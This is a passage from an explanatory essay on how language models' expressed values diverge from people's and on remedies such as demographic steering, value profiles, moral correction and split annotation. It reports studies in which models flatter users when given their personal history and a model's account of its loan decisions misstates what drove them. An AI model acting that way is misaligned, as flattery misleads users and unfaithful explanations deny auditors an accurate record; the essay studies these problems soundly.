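In the 2026 test of Phi-3 by Williams and colleagues, persona prompts and demographic fine-tuning both failed to reproduce the connections between people's answers. However, both usually brought answers to individual questions closer to the survey than no steering did. Fine-tuning did this for all ten groups, and naming the group in the prompt did it for every group except liberals. But the persona prompts also made the answers less varied, often reducing a group to a single stereotyped answer, while the fine-tuned versions often showed more disagreement within a group than the survey did.

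An average improvement can also hide harm to particular groups. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 open models to rate how offensive, polite or intimate 7,210 short texts were. They used the OpinionQA formula to compare the models' answers with 43,402 ratings from 971 people. Naming a group in the prompt improved the match for 10 of 11 base models. Among 12 tuned models, which are closer to the products people use, it improved the match for five, made no difference for two and worsened it for five.

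Naming people's demographic group in the prompt improved the tuned models' average match with White people and with men but worsened it with Black people, Asian people and women. The match fell most on offensiveness, where telling a model to answer as a Black person lowered its match with Black raters by 0.074. For Black women, the drop was 0.087. Larger models matched people better overall but responded no better to demographic prompts.

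The offensiveness ratings show what went wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the table compares each group's real difference from the average rater with the change that naming the group produced in tuned models:

| Group | Real difference from the average | Change when the prompt names the group |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White people | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian people | −0.003 | +0.010 |
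| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Black raters found the texts more offensive than average, but the prompt exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, yet the models treated women as much more easily offended. On politeness, Asian raters gave lower scores than average, but the prompt raised the models' scores.

In one example of this loss of variety, four women rated a Reddit comment that criticised men for telling women what to do with their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When told to answer as a woman, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama assigned 84 percent probability to "not offensive at all" and almost none to the top of the scale.

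These were rating tasks in English, and the models had at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial assistants. They are still strong evidence against using demographic prompts to remedy skew, because the groups that lost most are among those a developer would be trying to help.

### Steering by a person's own values

Steering by demographic label has a deeper problem that better models would not fix. If 80 percent of a group holds an opinion and a model attributes it to every member, the model is wrong about the other 20 percent. For those people, a steered answer can be worse than an unsteered one. This error doesn't show up in group averages, so a developer has to check the answers given to people who disagree with most of their group.

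In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much different kinds of information help a model predict an individual's judgments. A person's past ratings helped most. In the four largest datasets, short descriptions of the person's values, which a language model wrote from those ratings, kept more than 70 percent of the useful information. Demographics usually added little, except in OpinionQA, where party affiliation predicts a lot. OpinionQA is a standard test of demographic steering, and good results on it may overstate how much a demographic label reveals about people's views on other subjects.

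The same study grouped people by the values that best explained their ratings, and these groups predicted judgments better than demographic groups did. On OpinionQA, eight such groups did about as well as a separate profile for each person. A developer could let users choose among a few sets of values instead of keeping a detailed file on each user.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested value profiles on advice. They selected 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and paired them with dilemmas in which two values conflict. Another language model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. A match of 1 would mean that the order of values in the answers was exactly the same as the user's.

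| Information given to the model | Match with the user's values | Quality of reasoning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| The values most relevant to the request | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The same, with extra training for each value | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographics barely helped here, and a few relevant values worked better than the whole profile. The four methods that need no extra training ranked in the same order on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The last row shows a drop in quality, although human readers judged it to be smaller than the automatic rater did.

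Human readers also saw less of the benefit. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated expression of the chosen values at 4.62 for prompt-steered answers and 4.44 for ordinary ones. The study did not test whether users found the steered advice more helpful, which is what most of them would care about.

### Flattery and echo chambers

A model with information about a user's values can use it to give relevant advice, or just to agree with the user. Researchers call excessive agreement *sycophancy*. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied it using real conversations from 38 American college students, who sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries each over two weeks.

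The researchers gave several models stories from people who described their own behaviour and asked for advice, and checked whether the models pointed out any wrongdoing. Adding a summary of a student's past conversations made overly agreeable answers more common, by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, showed no significant change, so personal information doesn't have to produce flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models for the same problem, but only with extended reasoning switched off, so it is still unclear whether step-by-step reasoning helps.

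Jain and colleagues also had students rate political explanations that the model wrote with and without access to their past conversations. The explanations moved toward a student's views only when the model could infer those views, so better inference makes an echo chamber more likely. If opinion is divided 60–40, a model that gives each answer in those proportions disagrees with 48 percent of users. A model that mirrored each user perfectly would disagree with nobody, and people would hear less that might change their minds.

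Flattery can be hard for users to see. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes answers that praise what a user likes and disparage what the user dislikes, without ever mentioning the user's known preferences. In one case, the user had said she loved logical positivism, a school of philosophy, and the model favoured it when comparing it with a rival school.

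The user's request is the best guide to whether a one-sided answer is a fault. Someone who asks for the strongest case for logical positivism wants one, but someone who asks for a comparison wants both sides, even if the model knows which she prefers. Developers can check whether a model tailors its answers appropriately by sending the same request with and without the user's background. Information about the user's values should change advice about how to spend a free year, but not the assessment of an argument.

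Knowing a user's values also makes manipulation easier. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that a company or campaign could use a person's value profile to write messages that persuade them. They say responsible use requires informed consent that the user can withdraw, and suggest telling users when a model has tailored its content to their values.

### When the answer affects other people

If an answer affects only the person steering the model, steering settles whose values apply. A single woman deciding whether to leave a secure job for a riskier one can reasonably expect advice based on her own attitude to risk, and nobody else has an obvious claim to a say.

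Suppose a landlord uses a model to screen applications for a flat and tells it to favour people who share his religion. Dworkin would call this an external preference, because it concerns what other people get. The model may follow the landlord's values perfectly, but the applicants have to live with the result. They did not choose those values and may never learn what they were. An applicant could steer an assistant of her own, but the landlord's assistant would still determine whether she gets a viewing.

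The landlord might reply that it is his flat. That may justify preferring tenants who can pay the rent, but whether it also justifies a religious test depends on the law and on what he owes applicants. He doesn't settle either question by steering the model.

*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) studied a similar situation with loans. It used records of German credit decisions in which the lender had given considerable weight to applicants' sex and marital status and to whether they were foreign workers, about as much as to housing or length of employment. The researchers told five models how strongly the lender had weighted each factor, then inferred from the models' own decisions which factors had influenced those decisions.

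The models gave more weight to ordinary financial factors, such as the applicant's checking account, whose influence rose from 0.18 to 0.35 on the study's scale. But the influence of sex and marital status stayed about the same, and that of foreign-worker status fell in four models and rose in none. The models may have been resisting discrimination, or they may have been unable to follow the policy, since they were right about only 44 to 54 percent of applicants before they received it and stayed near chance afterwards. A simple statistical model reached 71.5 percent. Weller and Barkett say they can't yet tell which explanation is right, so applicants should not count on a model to ignore a discriminatory instruction.

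Applicants also cannot rely on a model's explanation of its decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 described foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 percent of cases, but gave it less weight in its decisions than that suggests. An auditor would have to examine many decisions, or apply Neuman's test by changing only an applicant's nationality.

Most cases are less clear than the landlord's. The woman who asks about a care home is using the model for advice, but her father will face the consequences of her decision. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that when a doctor uses a model to write clinical notes, the notes affect patients, relatives and insurers. They suggest considering who has no voice in the design and who is most likely to be harmed, but offer no formula for deciding which of the people affected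 count most.

Banning steering whenever an answer affects someone else would rule out most advice about families and work. It seems more reasonable to allow steering when the person already responsible for a decision makes the final choice, and to restrict it when the model itself grants or denies something important. The daughter can rethink what her father wants, but a rejected tenant may never reach anyone who can reconsider the decision.

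A community that steers a model faces the same choice, on a smaller scale, between matching its members' opinions and following the majority. A religious school might steer its chatbot toward the teachings of its faith, although some pupils don't accept them. If the school takes a vote, the majority can override those pupils, and if the head teacher decides, the pupils have no say. Steering by a community is easiest to defend when members can easily leave or use another assistant, which children often can't.

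### Users who never choose

Some people will never change a setting or describe their values, so a steerable model still needs a default. A model isn't neutral just because it has no instructions. When Occhipinti and colleagues named no group in the prompt, all the tuned models matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters on average across their tasks, and they matched people with college degrees better than people with less education.

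Value profiles show a similar pattern. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, ordinary answers correlated with users' values at −0.04 to 0.24, depending on which value the user put first. Their strongest method raised that range to 0.41 to 0.61. It helped every group but left a gap, and people who valued power, status or achievement remained the hardest to serve. Users who are poorly served by the default therefore have more work to do and may still get a poorer match.

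A developer could ask all users to answer 57 questions about themselves before using the model, but many would skip them. Inferring the answers from their conversations would bring back the risks of stereotyping and flattery. The developer still has to choose what users who don't steer the model get, whether that is a balanced answer, the majority's opinion or something else.

### Limits on what users may choose

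Developers also have to decide how far to let users change a model's values. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), an explicit instruction made the requested value the model's top priority in all 20 tests with GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max. The requested values included power and hedonism, which the models had ranked low without the instruction.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) found that some models are harder to steer than others. Claude 4 and Phi-4 moved little, especially when told to reject a value. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 were among the models that moved furthest both toward and away from values, even against benevolence and universalism, which concern the welfare of other people. A user's choice of product therefore limits how far they can steer it, and they probably don't know what that limit is.

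Resistance to steering can protect people, but it can also make a model less useful. According to *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), models trained to be helpful and harmless often fall back into that role when a user asks for a different character. For example, a trainee teacher who wants to practise with a simulated struggling student may get one who is too articulate, a limit that prevents no harm.

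Weller and Barkett want models to adopt an organisation's policy when it is legitimate and resist it when it is not. That is sensible, but someone has to define legitimacy. Without limits, steering would offer what Kazeev and Phan called a menu of biases, and the landlord could have the model discriminate by religion. Users can't set the limits themselves, because the landlord would remove the one that protects his applicants.

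## Correcting toward moral truth

A developer could forbid the landlord's religious test because it is wrong, whatever the landlord or the public thinks. Moral correction applies the same reasoning to the opinions a model expresses. Its supporters believe some moral answers are better than others. If so, a model has no defect when it gives the better answers more often than the public does, but needs correcting when it gives them less often, even if most people agree with it.

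In the earlier example of a minority's right, distribution matching would raise the share of answers denying that right from 20 to 70 percent. Moral correction would lower it to zero, if the minority really has the right.

On this view, a developer can't work out what to change by measuring value skew. The tolerant lean of most current models may be an improvement on national averages or a mistake, and a model with no skew could need the most correction if the population it matches is badly wrong.

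### What counts as a moral error

Moral correction makes sense only if people can be wrong about morality. Moral realists think people can be, because in their view moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks. For a realist, slavery was wrong even in societies where hardly anyone objected to it.

Some weaker views also allow for error. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) describe a form of constructivism on which the moral facts are whatever people would conclude if they reflected on their present moral opinions with full information. If someone believes that wasting food is always wrong but would drop the belief after such reflection, the belief is false, although only human attitudes make it so. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) points out that even a cultural relativist can find mistakes, because two members of one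 culture can disagree about what its practices require.

| View | What makes a moral answer right | When most people can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes | On any moral question |
| Constructivism | What people would accept after fully informed reflection | When reflection would change their minds |
| Cultural relativism | The practices of the culture | When they misjudge what those practices require |
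| Error theory | Nothing | No answer is right, so there is no truth to correct toward |

A developer can find some errors without choosing among these views, by looking for contradictions. Someone who believes that all adults may marry whom they like, and also that two women may not marry each other, has to give up one of the two beliefs. But they could become consistent by giving up the first belief and still opposing the marriage, so consistency alone doesn't show which belief is wrong.

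### Moral theories and moral experts

The most direct way to correct a model is to choose a moral theory. A utilitarian developer could write principles that favour whatever produces the most well-being, then train the model to judge its own answers by them. Dale and Saad call this a direct target, because it names the values themselves. An indirect target only describes how to find the values, for example as "whatever a virtuous person would choose", and leaves the model to work them out. The developer then doesn't have to choose a moral theory, but the model's conclusions are harder to check.

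Robinson found it hard to name anyone who recommends simply picking a moral theory. A developer can only pick the theory it *thinks* is true, and every theory seems to give badly wrong answers in some cases. A system that followed total utilitarianism, which favours the largest sum of well-being, might fill the world with as many people as it can hold. Moral theories are also very hard to state precisely, and a powerful system that misinterpreted one could do great damage.

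The developer could instead ask ethics experts to write answers for the model to learn from, or to rate the model's own answers. Robinson offers an analogy in favour of this. If finding the right moral theory is like finding the right theory of physics, a popular vote will produce a "folk morality" about as accurate as folk physics.

Robinson also points out a weakness in the analogy. People who disagree about morality often can't agree on what would count as good evidence, while people who disagree about a plain matter of fact usually can. Moral philosophers have not agreed on a theory, so the answers could depend largely on which experts are chosen. Relying on experts is easier to defend for narrower questions, such as whether an argument is valid or whether a policy has the effects its supporters claim.

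### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a target, *coherent extrapolated volition*, that depends on people's wishes but not on their present opinions. Kazeev and Phan summarise it as what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, more knowledgeable and more united.

Nobody knows how to work this out for the whole of humanity, but a developer could approximate parts of it by using the conclusions of deliberative polls, or by asking people what they would prefer if one of their factual beliefs turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan also want researchers to build systems that learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences.

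About 30 percent of adults believe that children need physical punishment. Suppose two thirds of them believe this because they think punishment is good for children, and would change their minds if they knew about the harm to development and mental health that the World Health Organization associates with it. Correcting their factual mistake would then reduce support to about 10 percent. The remaining 10 percent might think that a disobedient child deserves to be hit whatever the effects, so information about the effects would not change their minds.

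A rational and well-informed landlord may still prefer tenants of his own religion. Extrapolating his values removes this preference only if it changes something besides his knowledge. If a developer assumes that people would also become kinder, the result will be kinder, but the developer will have built its own idea of kindness into the procedure.

Kazeev and Phan object that the final test is still what humanity would want. If an idealised humanity approved of well-meant lies, a system that followed its wishes would tell such lies.

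### Competence within three constraints

Kazeev and Phan propose a floor that does not depend on anyone's wishes. A model should be as competent as possible, in the sense of solving the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. They borrow this structure from constrained optimisation:

$$\max_{y}\; C(y) \quad \text{subject to } y \text{ being accurate, honest and lawful}$$

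Here *y* is a possible response and *C(y)* is how well it solves the problem. A model may not violate any of the three constraints to solve the problem better. Refusing satisfies all three but solves nothing, so a model should refuse only when no other response satisfies them all.

Kazeev and Phan suggest a way to check each part against something other than people's approval:

| Part of the floor | What it answers to | Possible test |
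|---|---|---|
| Competence | Results | Whether a recommended treatment or business plan works, by a measure chosen in advance |
| Accuracy | Reality | Scores for forecasts and for well-judged confidence |
| Honesty | The model's own estimates | Whether its stated confidence matches those estimates when the wording of a question changes |
| Lawfulness | Rules that apply predictably and impersonally | Established measures of how predictable a country's rules are |

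A model that follows this scheme may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It may not exaggerate a treatment's chances of success to keep a patient taking it, even if doing so would improve her health. When a law requires the model to leave out information, as the European "right to be forgotten" can, the model should omit as little as the law allows and, where it legally can, tell the user about the omission. If a law requires a false statement, the model should refuse to discuss the topic. If the law also forbids refusing, no response satisfies the constraints, and the developer has to obey the law or stop operating in the country.

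The accuracy constraint alone would often require a model to contradict public opinion. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which the typical respondent in rich countries underestimates the share of the world's children who are vaccinated. A model matched to those respondents would repeat the error.

The floor is not a full moral theory, and Kazeev and Phan do not claim that it is. On disputes such as economic growth versus conservation, where no outside benchmark shows which side is right, they think the model should present the range of reasonable views.

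However, they expect a lot from it, writing that such commitments keep a model from endorsing caste segregation, domestic violence and normalised corruption. The ban on helping with bribes follows easily from lawfulness. The rest is harder to derive, since by their own figures corporal punishment in the home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, and 67 countries criminalise consensual sex between people of the same sex.

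Kazeev and Phan would answer that by lawfulness they mean predictable, impersonal rules, and that they don't claim every statute is just. But police could enforce a ban on gay relationships predictably and without favouritism. The accuracy constraint would stop a model from calling homosexuality an illness, but not from calling it morally wrong. Competence doesn't help either, because Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal decide which results count. A developer who wants its model to defend the minority's right therefore has to add a principle of equal treatment, which no measurement can confirm the way an outcome can confirm a forecast.

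### Whether the floor belongs to one culture

Critics say that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are the ideals of the Western Enlightenment, and that calling them a universal floor disguises this. Kazeev and Phan concede that their defence comes from a particular tradition, but reply that a standard's origin matters less than its structure. They argue that each part of the floor can be checked against an outside benchmark, while views on gender roles have no such benchmark, so a developer can only aggregate people's opinions about them.

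This reply works well for factual accuracy. For example, a vaccine is as safe in Jordan as in Sweden, no matter where the methods for testing it came from.

Benchmarks work less well for honesty. A benchmark can show that a model told a dying man something it represented as false, but not that doing so was wrong, and a family that expects doctors to soften bad news may think it was right. Someone still has to decide whether the standard that the benchmark measures should be binding.

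A religious developer could also supply an outside benchmark by requiring every answer to agree with scripture. The text does not change with public opinion, and scholars could check the answers against it. Kazeev and Phan would presumably not accept this benchmark as part of a universal floor, so they need a further reason for choosing their own four standards.

Kazeev and Phan argue that accuracy, competence, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal, so people with very different values have reason to want them. This is a better argument, but it mostly gives people a reason to want honest answers for *themselves*. A government that wants to stay in power may do better if its citizens' chatbots mislead them. Kazeev and Phan admit that agreement on honesty and lawfulness is likely but not guaranteed. Honesty and lawfulness are moral commitments, and a developer who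 adopts them should defend them as such.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Robinson quotes at length, argued in 2020 that the task is to find fair principles for AI, not true ones, because people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about what matters. Even a developer who had discovered the true moral theory could not convince everyone of it by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on those who disagree.

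Gabriel discusses several ways to find fair principles. People with different beliefs may already agree on some, such as basic human rights, even if for different reasons. They could also vote on which principles to adopt. Or a developer could ask which principles people would choose behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own moral beliefs or place in society.

Fair principles can differ from public opinion. In the earlier example, everyone behind the veil would have to consider a one-in-twenty chance of belonging to the minority, so many would presumably protect its right, even though most of the actual population would deny it. A developer that followed the choice made behind the veil would overrule the majority just as firmly as one that believed it had found the moral truth.

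Supporters of moral correction can reply that fairness is itself a moral ideal that some people reject. Robinson adds that people can disagree about what they would choose behind the veil of ignorance and about how much that choice should matter. For example, they might choose self-driving cars that give passengers no special protection, while most people in real life wanted cars that did. Agreement on general principles also tends not to settle particular cases. Even if everybody agreed that AI should judge actions by their consequences, they would probably disagree about which consequences count and how to weigh them.

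Gabriel's objection nevertheless limits what moral correction can justify. Being right about religious discrimination doesn't automatically entitle a company to decide the matter for a whole country. Like the argument from coercion, the objection is strongest when a system grants or refuses people something they need.

### Treating disagreement as evidence

Robinson compares moral disagreement with two simpler kinds. In the first, Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. A system that advises them should treat their opinions as evidence about whether it is open. In the second, Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling. They don't disagree about any facts, so the system should look for a fair compromise.

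Emma thinks that she and Fred have a duty to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they don't. If there are moral facts, either Emma or Fred is mistaken, as in the cinema example. But they may also owe each other a compromise, as in the holiday example. Robinson finds no general reason to favor correcting the mistake over compromising, or the reverse.

A system that treats moral opinions as evidence can remain uncertain about which theory is true and still reach a decision. The most popular rule for this is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. The system gives each theory a probability, estimates how good or bad each option would be if that theory were true, and chooses the option with the best average:

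$$EC(a) = \sum_i p_i \, c_i(a)$$

Here *p* is the probability of theory *i*, and *c(a)* is the moral value of option *a* according to that theory.

Suppose the system takes its probabilities from a survey, so that each view gets a weight equal to its share of the public. With invented figures for the moral cost of each option, Emma and Fred's case might look like this:

| View | Weight | Cost of keeping the money | Cost of giving it away |
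|---|---|---|---|
| There is a strict duty to help people in need | 0.25 | 20 | 0 |
| There is no duty, and the sacrifice is needless | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| Promises to the family come first | 0.15 | 0 | 6 |
| Weighted total | | 5.0 | 2.1 |

Giving the money away has the lower expected loss, so the system would tell them to give it away, although 75 percent of the public would have them keep it. Under majority matching, the system would tell them to keep it. It would do the same under a rule that Dale and Saad call My Favorite Theory, which follows the most probable theory and ignores how much is at stake on the others.

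The verdict depends on the penalties as much as on the weights. If the penalty for failing in a strict duty were 8 instead of 20, keeping the money would total 2.0 and the system would reverse its advice. Dale and Saad point out that it is unclear how to compare such penalties across theories that disagree about what matters. A theory with very little weight can also determine the result if its penalties are extreme. With a weight of only 0.01, a penalty of 1,000 adds 10 to an option's total, and 10 is twice the larger total in the table.

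This method also doesn't reliably protect a minority. In the earlier example, 70 percent of the population would deny a right and 30 percent would grant it. If supporters rate the wrongness of denying it at 10 and opponents rate the wrongness of granting it at 2, the expected wrongness is 3.0 for denying it (0.3 × 10) and 1.4 for granting it (0.7 × 2), so the minority keeps its right. But if the opponents feel as strongly as the supporters, the figure for granting it rises to 7.0 and the minority loses. A developer could avoid this by giving the opponents' view less weight than its popularity suggests, but would then be relying on its own judgment of that view.

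People may disagree about the method as well. Robinson imagines a dispute over compulsory seat belts in which people also disagree about whether to settle it by compromise or by weighing evidence. The system could use one of those methods to settle the disagreement about method, but people could disagree about that choice too, so the designer has to choose a starting point without complete agreement or certainty.

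Robinson would choose the design with the least *moral risk*, meaning the chance of a moral mistake and how bad it would be. That risk depends partly on the quality of the information. A system that guessed people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases might be much riskier than one that consulted moral philosophers, but better information about the public could reverse that ranking. Moral risk gives developers a useful way to compare designs, though Robinson acknowledges that it does not favour any one approach in general.

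### Whether evolved moral beliefs track the truth

All these methods rely on at least some human moral judgments as a guide to what is right. Dale and Saad examine a reason to doubt those judgments. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have grounds for holding it. *Evolutionary debunking arguments* apply similar reasoning to moral beliefs. Natural selection shaped these beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and they could have done so whether or not they were true.

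The most ambitious version of the argument is that all our values are deeply mistaken and that we have no way to repair them. Moral correction would then have no target. Distribution matching would also lose one of its defences, that public opinion is evidence of what is right.

Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial, and they consider the sweeping versions arguably the least plausible. If an argument would overturn most of what people believe, they may have more reason to reject it than to give up their beliefs. Constructivists have a partial defence. They think moral facts depend on human attitudes, so learning that evolution shaped those attitudes does not refute them. But even a constructivist may have to give up particular beliefs that would not survive reflection on their origins.

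Narrower arguments can support correcting a model against the majority's view. If people distrust outsiders because distrust once helped small groups compete, widespread distrust is poor evidence that outsiders deserve it. Dale and Saad warn that a model could take this reasoning too far. If it learned to reject every belief with tribal origins, it might also reject the belief that people should take special care of their friends and families.

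They conclude that an advanced system should err toward changing its values too little, and that people should be able to correct it later. A system that misses a good argument may stay wrong for a while, but one that accepts a bad argument could become dangerous. For this reason they favour a *parliamentary approach*:

1. Assemble several AI systems that differ in their moral outlook, their training or their instructions.
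2. Give the power to act to the group, so that no member can act alone.
3. Act only if a large majority or all of the members agree.
4. Replace or update members when the group makes mistakes.

As a test, they suggest using three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4, perhaps fine-tuned to argue as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral rules and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would give the copies a debunking argument against the belief that early death is bad, backed by fabricated evidence. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. One vote against would prevent the killing.

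The parliament reaches a different result from the weighted average in Emma and Fred's case. Three members who each held one of the views in the table would not agree to give the money away, so the couple would keep it. Any member could block an action, but a member with an extreme theory could not force one on the others by claiming enormous stakes.

Requiring unanimity adds more safety when the members differ more. If each of three members would approve a terrible action one time in ten, and their errors were independent, all three would approve it one time in a thousand. Copies of one model may well make the same errors, in which case the risk could stay close to one in ten. Unanimity also blocks some good actions. If each member independently approved a good action 80 percent of the time, all three would approve it only 51 percent of the time.

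Dale and Saad assume that doing nothing for a while is usually safer than acting, and they name combat and motorway driving as exceptions. Existing injustice is another exception, because a deadlocked parliament does nothing for a minority that already lacks a right. In a chatbot, deadlock would usually mean declining to give an opinion. Dale and Saad present the approach as a proposal for researchers to test, so there is no evidence yet that it works.

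### Reformers and censors

A developer that tries to correct a model toward the moral truth can rely only on its own beliefs about that truth. Dale and Saad describe *externalism*, the view that what people should do depends on the moral facts, whatever their evidence suggests. An externalist would tell the developer to align its model with what is actually right. A reformer who wants to end religious discrimination and a censor who wants to stamp out a religion could both believe they were following that instruction. Both would write down their principles, train a model on them, and take public disagreement as a sign that the public is wrong.

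Kazeev and Phan write that developers can already train models to share the values of an environmentalist, a nationalist, a party official or a devout traditionalist. They also report that some governments require models to endorse specified claims.

Reformers can reply that every developer acts on contestable beliefs. A developer that matches its model to the public must believe that the public's opinions deserve repeating, and if it is wrong, it will spread the error just as widely. This is true, but that developer can at least use a new survey to check whether its model matches public opinion, while no developer can use one to check a model against the moral facts.

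The floor of accuracy and honesty constraints does separate some censors from reformers. A censor often needs a model to deny an event, hide a law or misreport what opponents believe, and the constraints forbid all of these. But they don't rule out a censor who reports every fact correctly and values obedience more than freedom.

Publicity offers some protection in that case. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with its reasons, and to let researchers, regulators and affected communities challenge it. A developer could also ask whether it would want a rival with the opposite convictions to have the same power. If not, it has good reason to make only corrections it can defend to people outside its own circle, and to make them easy to reverse.

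### What researchers can measure besides agreement

A developer that corrects a model also needs a way to tell whether the model has improved. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers, published between 2020 and mid-2025, that test the moral competence of language models. All but one test the verdicts a model reaches. Three quarters compare those verdicts with a reference answer, which may come from paid crowd workers or experts.

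If the reference answers come from a crowd, a moral competence score largely measures representativeness. Expert answers avoid this problem but are scarcer. One of the tests in the survey has only eight cases, all from medical ethics. Snoswell and colleagues also argue that many moral questions have no single correct answer, because reasonable people disagree about them.

They counted how many papers tested something else, and the counts overlap because one paper can test several things:

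| What the test examines | Papers | Share of the 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons the model gives for its verdict | 33 | 48% |
| Consistency across similar or repeated cases | 28 | 41% |
| Whether it recognises which facts matter morally | 23 | 33% |
| Whether it can adopt a different moral outlook on request | 13 | 19% |
| Whether a verdict is within reasonable bounds | 10 | 15% |
| Whether it knows when it needs more information | 3 | 4% |

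Some of these tests depend on contested judgments, such as which verdicts count as reasonable. A model that discriminates against the same group every time would pass a test of consistency. Censors can use a model's ability to adopt a different outlook as readily as reformers can.

Recognising the relevant facts and asking for missing ones are less divisive goals. Suppose the woman with the sick father gives a model a long account of bills, appointments and family arguments, and mentions once that he begged her not to move him. A utilitarian and a believer in strict duties may disagree about what she should do, but both would want the model to notice his plea, or to ask about his wishes if she hadn't mentioned them. A developer can train and test for these abilities without first deciding which of the two is right.

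Existing tests seldom measure them well. In almost all the papers Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, researchers had picked out the morally relevant details and put them in the question. Only one paper gave models an unfiltered stream of information and left them to find the details. Sixty-six of the papers used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training. Nearly all the moral frameworks behind the cases came from Western philosophy and psychology.

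A good result may also be a poor guide to what a model will do, since Snoswell and colleagues report that a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether it acts on them. A model that correctly explains why a landlord should not reject tenants for their religion might still do so when the landlord lets it decide on applications, so a developer has to test its decisions as well as its explanations.

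## Using different remedies for different kinds of question

The landlord's assistant faces several kinds of question in a single application. Whether the applicant's income covers the rent is a factual question, the tone of a rejection letter is a question of manners, and whether religion is an acceptable ground for rejection is a moral question. A survey of public opinion might help with the letter, but it would be a poor way to check the income or decide about religion. Some proposals therefore combine remedies instead of using one for every question.

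### Splitting up the annotators' work

Coyne thinks developers ask annotators for too many things at once. OpenAI told the InstructGPT annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could follow that instruction by applying company policy, their own view of harm or the community's view. If annotators interpret it differently, the reward model learns a mixture of all three. Even helpfulness has separate parts, such as correctness and length.

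He recommends splitting annotation into separate qualities, each with its own annotators, instructions and way of combining the answers. The right set-up depends on what makes an answer correct:

| Judgment | Coyne's example | Who should supply the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The designers, perhaps with evidence of what customers like |
| Factual accuracy | Is its advice on a drug dose correct? | People with relevant knowledge |
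| Offensiveness | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | A sample of the community, with the percentages preserved |
| Political controversy | Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | A representative panel whose decision binds the company |

Designers may decide questions of style because the product and its reputation are theirs. Coyne sees another advantage in letting them decide, because they remain clearly responsible for the result, whereas a company that defers to a panel can blame the panel.

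The last row is the most debatable. Coyne accepts that the question of who won the election has a correct answer, but he thinks the choice between stating it and declining to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy. Under his scheme, a panel could require a model to withhold a plain fact. Kazeev and Phan would object, because their floor allows a refusal only when no accurate, honest and lawful answer is available.

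Separate annotation also requires somebody to decide how much each quality counts, for instance when an answer is accurate but offensive. Coyne replies that ordinary training already makes this trade-off implicitly, and that a developer can also ask whether designers, evidence or a panel should set the weights. Splitting the work takes more computing power, but he cites some evidence that rating aspects separately works better than giving one overall rating.

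### Standards for the role a system plays

Coyne divides up the judgments that go into one model, while Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would set different standards for different systems. They argue that preferences are a bad target for any system, because people's preferences change, depend on context and don't fully express their values. Adding up many people's preferences makes this worse, since it mixes judgments about a particular norm, such as whether an answer is polite, with whatever else people like.

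In their proposal, each system follows the standards appropriate to its social role, and everyone with a stake in that role negotiates those standards. The landlord's assistant would have to meet the standards of a good letting agent, and applicants would have a say in them. A homework tutor would follow different standards and might withhold the answer a pupil wants. A general-purpose chatbot would aim for the ideal of a good assistant.

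People may find it easier to agree on a role than on values. A Catholic and a Muslim might each prefer neighbours of their own faith and still agree that rental agents should ignore religion, since either could be the next applicant. But somebody has to decide who has a stake, and a landlord who can buy another product has little reason to negotiate. The role of a general assistant is also too broad to settle much about abortion or gun control. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their alternatives as a research agenda, and the closest real attempts so far have involved asking members of the public what rules a chatbot should follow.

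### Rules from 1,002 Americans

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project turned public input into the 2023 model trained on the public's principles:

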